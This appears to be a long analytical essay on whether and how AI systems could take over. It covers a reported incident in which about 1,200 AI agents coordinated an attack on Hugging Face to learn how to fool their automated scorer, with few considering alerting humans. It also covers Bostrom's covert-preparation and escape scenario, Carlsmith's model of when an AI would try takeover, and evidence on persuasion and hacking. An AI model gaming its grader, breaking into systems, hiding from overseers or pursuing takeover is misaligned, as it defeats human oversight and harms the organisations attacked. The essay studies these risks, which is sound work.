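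But they did not behave like one mind. Agents ignored each other's requests to wait, overwrote each other's work, and sometimes posted under the wrong name. One announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another proposed an experiment to benefit the group, then dropped its own attempt because it judged that the risk to its exercise outweighed the value of what the others would learn.

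About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but this is weak evidence of disagreement among the copies. METR counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined. At most about 53 of these agents stayed out, so some 450 of those who never joined must have come from outside this group. New arrivals during the attack also tended to join quickly, so most of the 450 probably missed it because their runs had already ended or because they arrived too late.

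Some agents objected. One recognized the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this social engineering (tricking people instead of computers), and the agent that had asked for permission obeyed. Many others recognized that the attack was outside their task but carried on. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

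This weakens the hope that separate instances will automatically keep each other in check. It is not a fair test of Drexler's proposal, however, because METR describes no agents assigned to expose the others, and some agents saw no easy way to report what they had found.

The agents shared the aim of getting a passing score. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to know how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR took 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and used AI to classify their reasons for joining. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

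These reasons don't suggest a plan to control the world, or even OpenAI. Thousands of similar agents had similar problems, so a solution for one was likely to help the rest. Such cooperation might disappear once the agents' tasks put them in competition. But METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so its report can't rule that out.

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that later agents could use the same kind of cooperation to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it, and gradually take over the company's work.

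Cotra's forecast requires the agents to have a goal that lasts much longer than an exercise. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. The incident is good evidence that agents can organize themselves on a large scale, which removes one reason for thinking such a group impossible. It is much weaker evidence that they would stay united for longer or in pursuit of power.

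The group also depended on computers it did not control. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had already lost most of its momentum when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

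## By what steps could a superintelligence take control, and what could limit it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on computers that somebody else could switch off. An AI that tried to take over the world would have to end that kind of dependence before people switched it off. Bostrom's 2014 book has the best-known account of how it might do so. The account starts from six "cognitive superpowers", which Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 8*.

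| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

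Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Being better at hacking than any person, or than any one country's intelligence service, would not be enough.

An AI wouldn't need all six skills at the start, because some could produce others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research but hopeless with people could redesign itself to have better social skills. This makes intelligence amplification the most important item on the list. A rich AI could also make up for some missing skills by hiring people who had them.

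However, an AI can't always turn one advantage into another. Wealth, for example, is only useful to an AI while people honour its claim to it. One member of Grace's reading group worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets rather than tolerate this, and that people who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person.

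The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption behind the whole list that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's example is humans, who gained their power over the physical world through a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

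### The four phases

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Each one requires things that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

| Phase | What happens | Resources required | Secrecy required | Physical means required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at helping them improve it | The developer's hardware and staff | None | None of its own |
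| Recursive self-improvement | The AI does most of the work of improving itself and gains any superpowers it lacked | Enough hardware to keep improving | Its developers don't see the danger, or don't stop it | None, if better software is enough |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it has to | Money and computers outside its developers' control | Nearly complete, for as long as the preparations take | People or machines that will act for it |
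| Overt implementation | The AI carries out its plan openly, and may kill people at the outset | Enough to defeat any opposition | None | Weapons or an equivalent, and a way to run its computers without people |

The self-improvement phase has to produce an enormous gain. By the end of it "the system is strongly superintelligent", according to a passage from Bostrom in a blogger's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020). Bostrom models the rate of improvement as

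dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the AI does all the work itself, so that O = I, and R stays at 1. Intelligence then grows exponentially, from 1 to about 22,000 after ten units of time. But if improvements get harder as fast as the AI gets smarter, so that R = I, it only reaches 11. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that Bostrom had not considered the case where R rises with intelligence. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for a machine that improves itself.

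In the covert phase, the AI has to acquire money, hardware and helpers without alerting anyone who could stop it. Payments and network traffic leave records that could expose it, but only if people look at them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves on a large scale while making little effort to hide.

Physical means are the least developed part of the scenario. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reduces the book's central argument to a few premises. One of them is that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Assuming it has the physical means is very different from assuming it has the cognitive ones. A datacentre needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. If the AI kills people at the outset, it must already have machines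 that can do all the work of keeping datacentres running, including making more machines. If it leaves people alive to do the work, it needs some way to make them obey.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know what methods a superintelligence would use, but he concludes that it would probably reshape the Earth's resources to suit its own goals, at least if it had no intellectual peers and people had not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Both conditions matter because his scenario seems to depend more on the absence of opponents than on extraordinary ability. In the same chapter, he suggests that even humanity's present intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, if whoever had it was patient, careful about existential risks, internally united and unopposed.

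### Routes that nobody has foreseen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it's a mistake to ask exactly how a superintelligence would take over. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that we can predict who will win a contest without predicting how, just as we know a strong chess engine will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. They expect a superintelligence to win by methods that people wouldn't recognize as possible, especially in areas we understand poorly, such as biology and our own minds. According to *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the book's online notes, such machines could develop their own infrastructure and rapidly make the world uninhabitable.

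This is a good reply to anyone who says, "I can't think of a way for it to take over, so it can't." People defending a computer network often can't describe the attack that will defeat them, because if they could, they would already have fixed the weakness. Being unable to think of how a superintelligence could take over is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't.

But the chess analogy assumes what needs to be proved. We are confident that the engine will beat the amateur because they start with the same pieces, under fixed rules, and engines have won many games like this one. There is no record of superintelligences attempting takeovers. The handicap games also showed that even a much better player loses if the starting position is bad enough, and an AI in a datacentre wouldn't start with the same resources as the rest of the world.

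Unforeseen obstacles may be as common as unforeseen routes. The number of routes also matters less if they have a common bottleneck. Suppose there are 100 routes to takeover and each independently has a 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

But if all 100 routes require the AI to keep its computers running without human help, and it has only a 20 percent chance of managing this, its overall chance of taking control can't be more than 20 percent. The AI also can't try the routes one after another if people shut it down after its first visible failure.

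The online notes also define intelligence in a way that makes the conclusion easier to reach. They use the word to refer to a machine's capabilities, and describe the machines in question as "radically capable at predicting and steering the world". A machine that can steer the world well enough can take it over, almost by definition. We still need to know whether a machine far better than us at thinking would also be that good at steering the world.

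### Experiments, factories and permits

Amodei expects AI to change the world enormously, but he also believes in "diminishing returns to intelligence". In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. He said that in chess and Go, more intelligence keeps helping up to an extremely high level, while in biology, experiments and regulators limit the pace.

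Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and three years of experiments and construction. A machine that thinks instantly would still need three years. The delay wouldn't stop an AI that can wait, but it would lengthen the covert phase, when people might discover the plan.

One reply is that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments. Participants in the forum discussion of Amodei's views argued that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard, and that experiments beyond those needed to find the laws mostly save calculation. But an AI could know all of physics and still have no idea what a dog is, because the laws don't specify what the world contains. It would have to learn biology from data, though it might learn far more from each experiment than we do. If it needed only a third as many experiments and factories, the three years could shrink to one.

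Amodei himself gave another reply, which was that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go off to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. His speed limit applies to AI that works within human society and improves it humanely. An AI that wanted to seize control wouldn't wait for a drug regulator's approval, so regulation mainly slows the AIs that obey it, though physical delays slow them all. This may explain how Amodei can believe in diminishing returns and still give his country of geniuses a fairly good chance of taking over.

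### The limits of prediction

Plans depend on predictions, and some things are unpredictable however intelligent you are. In a chaotic system, a small error in what you know about the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at ε₀ and doubles every day, then after t days it is

ε(t) = ε₀ · 2ᵗ.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its starting size. That takes about 10 days. A superintelligence with instruments a million times more precise would get only about 20 more days, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. To get from 30 days to 60, it would need another billionfold improvement. Weather forecasts have a similar problem. They are fairly good for a few days, but after about 10 days they are less accurate than a guess based on the historical climate.

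If human brains are also chaotic, nobody could reliably predict what a particular person will do weeks from now, which would make precise long-term manipulation harder. But fraudsters don't need to predict their victims' exact thoughts, because they can see how a victim responds and adjust. Similarly, people cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs that work in any weather. In the example, an agent that can measure and correct the chaotic system once a day keeps the error within about twice its starting size.

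Chaos is therefore a serious limit on an AI that makes one plan and carries it out in secret without further information, but a much weaker one on an AI that can keep watching and acting. Opponents can use feedback too, and they can make their own choices unpredictable, for example by deciding at random which datacentres to inspect.

Benthall tried to show more generally that an AI can't improve its predictions much by rewriting itself. He argued that it could make its calculations more accurate only until they were perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't sensibly choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it would need more data or better hardware, both of which have to come from outside. He concluded that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who has access to data.

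All of this is true of an AI that is sealed off from the world. But knowing that a limit exists is of little use unless we know how far away it is, and a system could become vastly better than any human before its calculations were perfect. Developers also give AIs large amounts of data and hardware, and often internet access. Benthall's argument works best as a reason to control these resources.

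The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) applied a similar idea to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They expect AI to be far better than people at tasks with clear, quick feedback. But they think extra thinking helps less over longer time horizons, because the world is so unpredictable. For example, a chief executive's ten-year plan depends on many events that no analysis could predict. They also expect people to have powerful AI tools that pursue only short-term goals. If so, an AI with a long-term plan would have to defeat people with those tools, and its skill at long-term planning would give it only a small advantage.

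I find this argument more convincing about ten-year plans than about takeover as a whole. An AI might not need a long plan if it could gain power in many short steps, each making the next easier. Cortés could not have planned the whole conquest of Mexico before he landed. An AI that was no better than humans at long-term strategy could still win through speed, numbers or better technology. The argument also depends on people being able to trust their short-term tools, which would be doubtful if the tools and the adversary were copies of the same model.

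### Does persuasion turn intelligence into power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should be concerned about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Humans have gained most of their power from technology, with little change to their brains, and AI is another such technology. They therefore think we should compare AI with people who use AI, since it is unrealistic to pit it against unaided people.

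They also argue that people will give AIs important responsibilities only after the AIs have proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail before it gained much responsibility. This should catch clumsy systems, but it wouldn't catch the AI in Bostrom's covert phase, which behaves well so that people will trust it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance in some tasks. They made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

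The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

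| Human persuaders | Change in rating compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human.

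The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. So the AI's lead is no evidence that it had found a deep way to control minds, though it may not need one if it can talk to millions of people at once.

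In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but the experiment tested only tiny sums of money.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. An effect that lasts an hour might be enough to get someone to open a door or approve a payment. It wouldn't give an AI loyal followers unless the AI could keep talking to them, and nobody tested whether repeated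 conversations have a cumulative effect.

The results count against the idea that expert humans are close to the ceiling on persuasion, at least in text. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because few people would see a small donation to charity that way. The human persuaders also had no AI help, since the researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. The researchers also didn't test conversations in person, people who would never sign up for such a study, or arguments against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A takeover might require an AI to persuade an official to hand over authority while colleagues argued against it.

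### Networks and laboratories

Hacking is the superpower with the most direct recent evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tested one of Anthropic's models in April 2026 and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the previous best model.

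Anthropic's Mythos Preview at first got stuck on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. In later tests, it completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Sceptics who thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was overdone pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

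In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that newer models have substantially exceeded both trends, but it isn't clear whether this is a new, faster trend.

These simulations were easier than real attacks. Researchers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, and could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke into a real company without being told to, but the company eventually locked them out.

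Neither result shows whether an AI could keep control of the systems it had broken into. A takeover would require holding many systems for a long time while their owners tried to get them back, and owners can disconnect or replace a computer. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

Evidence about the physical world is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with some safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, each person attempted tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus.

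Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

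The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the results suggest that models that beat experts on written biology tests did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

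The trial's more important limitation for judging a superintelligence is that it tested novices using older models. An AI that wanted laboratory work done might hire professionals who didn't know what the work was for, or use automated equipment. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. The result supports Amodei's point that putting knowledge to use takes people and equipment, but it doesn't show how much a far more intelligent adviser could speed up the work.

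### Easy by many routes, or uncertain by a few

Whether takeover would be easy or merely possible makes a big difference. Carlsmith's framework for working out when an AI would try adds two factors to the three he mentioned to Patel: how bad a failed attempt would be for the AI, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of its best peaceful alternative, and p its chance of success. It does better by trying if

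pS + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F)/(S − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 80. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If failure is much worse, say −100 because people would delete it, the threshold rises to 90 percent. But an AI that is 99.9 percent sure of success should try even if the peaceful alternative is worth 99. At those odds, a slight preference for ruling the world is enough to justify an attempt, and the threat of punishment hardly deters it.

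The number of routes has a similar effect. Suppose developers train an AI to refuse particular kinds of wrongdoing, and this training has a 90 percent chance of closing each route, independently of the others. They have a 73 percent chance of closing all the routes if there are three, but only about a 0.5 percent chance if there are 50. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that won't lie, for example, may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own definition.

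Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments from Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on the premise that some AIs could take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a wide variety of methods. If that's true, nearly any ambition in such an AI is dangerous. But if takeover is uncertain and only a few methods could work, developers don't need to get an AI's goals exactly right. A strong aversion to hacking and deception, close monitoring of those few methods and a decent alternative to takeover might be enough to deter it from trying.

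AIs could still take control without anything that looks like an attack, such as through the lawful economic competition that Patel expects AI firms to win. They would never have to risk everything on one attempt, so the calculation above wouldn't deter them. Some people consider this outcome much less bad than a violent takeover.

Carlsmith accepts that later systems may be powerful enough for the classic argument to apply. He hopes that weaker systems, for which takeover is still uncertain, can help people with computer security and safety research before then. He is more optimistic about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing several AIs with different values from coordinating to take over.

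## Would a single system get far enough ahead of its rivals?

To take over the world alone, a superintelligence would need a lead over other AIs as well as over humans. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to reshape the world if it had no intellectual peers, but it might have several. If a few companies have AIs of similar ability, people facing one hostile system could use the others against it, and those others might resist it for reasons of their own. A machine could then be far more intelligent than any human and still be in the position of one strong country among many.

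An agent that can beat any one opponent may still lose to all of them together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) rated countries' ability to wage war using Elo, the chess rating system. He guessed that Germany was about 400 points above Poland in 1939, which by the chess formula gives Germany an expected score of 91 percent. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them an expected score of only 15 percent.

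### How a lead of months could become decisive

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a fast enough rise in capability could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive strategic advantage. According to Grace's summary, the leaders in some earlier technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A lead like that would hardly matter if AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, but if it took days, the first project would probably finish before the second began. Bostrom also considered a second project that starts its rise before the first has finished. Because progress gets faster along the way, a project that starts slightly behind could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

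Suppose capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

A four-month lead gives a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month.

"Capability" here could be anything that doubles regularly, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, so this factor isn't a ratio of power. An AI that can do a 16-hour task isn't 16 times as powerful as one that can do a one-hour task. Both can carry out an attack that requires only one-hour tasks, but only the leader can carry out one that requires a ten-hour task. The weaker system may also have more computers, money or allies, and defending may be easier than attacking.

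### Doubts about large jumps

Grace doubts that one project will get so far ahead. A project could do it through one big jump, or by growing slightly faster than everyone else for a long time. A long run of faster growth is very unlikely to be luck, so it would also require some unusually valuable discovery that nobody else had. No human invention has yet allowed one group to leave all the others behind permanently, probably because people share so much information. Human-level AI would have been far beyond the technology of Grace's time, but it could still have arrived in smaller steps. Developers would probably build AIs that improve themselves a little before any that improve themselves a lot, so the whole field would already be moving fast by the time the second kind appeared.

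Grace also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought getting many details right mattered more. But his experience ended in the 1990s, and no system he worked on could do AI research itself.

Keeping a discovery secret also has disadvantages. Grace thinks a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power, even though it could have looked like a way to become rapidly cleverer. An inventor who shared writing would have been able to read other people's books.

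Christiano, who contributed a guest section to Grace's summary, made a similar argument about money. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of world output in 2014. One reader objected that a project could dominate with much less if it concentrated on armies or stole what it needed. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force.

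The required gain is smaller now because AI developers are much richer. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of a single leading training run at close to $1 billion. A developer that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, which is still very large but much easier to imagine than a 10,000-fold gain.

### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

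Christiano expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted this and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Based on history, he thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and just under four months, and companies sometimes get that far ahead of their rivals.

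No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its technology from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to keep its secrets better, because it would have to guard far fewer people for far less time. Leaks depend on people, so he didn't expect them to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

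Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a winner would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. The leader can use everything its rivals publish as well as its own secret ideas, so it can stay ahead while producing only a small share of the world's new ideas.

He later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Imagine two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Now suppose that 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance hardly grows, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less time. The wind represents public research. If the leader produces only a small part of the overall progress,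 its lead in months shrinks as progress speeds up.

The result of the formula above depends heavily on what causes the speed-up. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months, or one doubling, ahead. The doubling time then falls to one month.

If each project speeds up only when its own AI reaches some level, the leader gets four months of fast progress before the follower gets any, and its advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. But if everyone speeds up at once because the new methods are public, the follower stays one doubling behind, so the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 2. A doubling now takes one month instead of four, so the lead shrinks from four months to one. Bostrom's argument therefore requires most of the speed-up to come from things only the leader has.

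A single system could get far enough ahead if a company used its best AI to do research and didn't let anyone else have it. Kokotajlo thought that a company would probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he didn't say how he arrived at that figure. In the discussion of his review, one reader pointed out that different projects may lead in different areas. If one company has the best AI for hacking and another has the best for biology, neither has a general lead.

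Kokotajlo also questioned what the leader would have to defeat. Christiano had granted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism with the help of its technology, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company. If small organizations can gain control of large ones, as Cortés's expedition did, an AI might need only a lead in political influence within one powerful country.

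### How large are the leads now?

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models held the top position between the end of that lead and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Among them, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long a company can stay in front. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's own o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Very small differences in score also count as changes of leader. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 161.0, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

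Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure counts an open model as having caught up if it was plausibly as good as the closed one, and the lag is six months if its estimated score has to be higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, so the true lag may be longer.

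Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The table shows the toy model's results for leads of these lengths.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Four months (closed models over open ones) | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
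| Seven months (American models over Chinese ones) | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption, which Kokotajlo withdrew, that a lead stays the same length while progress gets much faster. Leads currently look too small and brief for any one model to dominate the others. But most of these measurements come from a period when people did most of the research, so they can't show whether leads will grow once AIs do it.

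### What companies haven't released

Public rankings compare released models, but a company's best system may be one nobody outside has used. Delaney and Acharya note that companies keep leading models in-house for months before releasing them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and it didn't plan to release that model for months.

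If the leader holds its models back for H₁ months and the follower for H₂, the true lead is

public lead + H₁ − H₂.

If the leader and the follower wait equally long to release their models, the public lead equals the true lead. If the leader waits eight months and the follower two, a public lead of two months means a true lead of eight. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to have more reason to wait as their models get better at AI research, since selling such a model would help competitors catch up. This is close to Kokotajlo's prediction that the leading companies would "go quiet".

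An unreleased model is also worth stealing, and theft could erase a lead much faster than Kokotajlo's example of the atomic bomb suggests. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only the computers to run it.

Security doesn't seem strong enough to rule this out. Google said its protections for Gemini 2.5 met the second of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. The fifth is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. In July 2025, an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A leader that relied on secrecy would need much better security throughout its takeoff.

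### What rivals might do

Projects trailing the leader could combine against it by sharing research or refusing to sell it what it needs. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If progress depends more on computing power, a coalition could pool its chips fairly easily. He added that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. That may be true, but a broad alliance of governments and companies dominating the world would be very different from one AI taking over.

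Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage rivals that get close to building a superintelligence. A state about to build one threatens the others because it could either lose control of the machine and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project early, by secretly damaging training runs or even bombing datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could deter any state from trying to dominate.

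The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear arsenals. These precedents show that leaders think about preventive attacks, but they also give a leading AI project some reason to doubt that its rivals would carry one out.

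Deterrence by sabotage also requires rivals to notice in time. Satellite images can show a large datacentre, but not whether the company inside has found a better algorithm. If capability doubles every month, a government that takes four months to discover a breakthrough and agree on a response will face a system 16 times as capable as it was at the time of the breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about datacentres, which would help, and clear warnings about which actions would provoke which response. These measures are better suited to a race between governments than to an AI hiding its abilities from its developers.

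The leader could use sabotage too. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that, to dominate, an actor only needs to halt its rivals' technological development permanently while continuing its own. A small lead might be enough if the leader used it early to disable the other projects. But the essay points out that a country with nuclear weapons could retaliate. The attacker would need to prevent retaliation or be able to tolerate it. A threat to cities might not deter an AI that didn't care about people, but the AI would still need its datacentres and power stations.

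Rival AIs might also join forces against humans. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems deciding to defect and form "a new coalition in which AIs call the shots instead of humans", which he compared to a coup or a revolution. No member would need a lead over the others. The members would have to agree on how to share power, and they would face the problem Drexler raised, that members can gain by exposing the coalition. But if they preferred a bargain with one another to continued human control, a close race between developers would do little to protect us.

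### Losing control without a winner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

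Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI may survive while a more cautious competitor goes bankrupt. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that grew rich through automation could lobby for laws that favoured more of it, and people whose labour no longer mattered would find those laws harder to resist.

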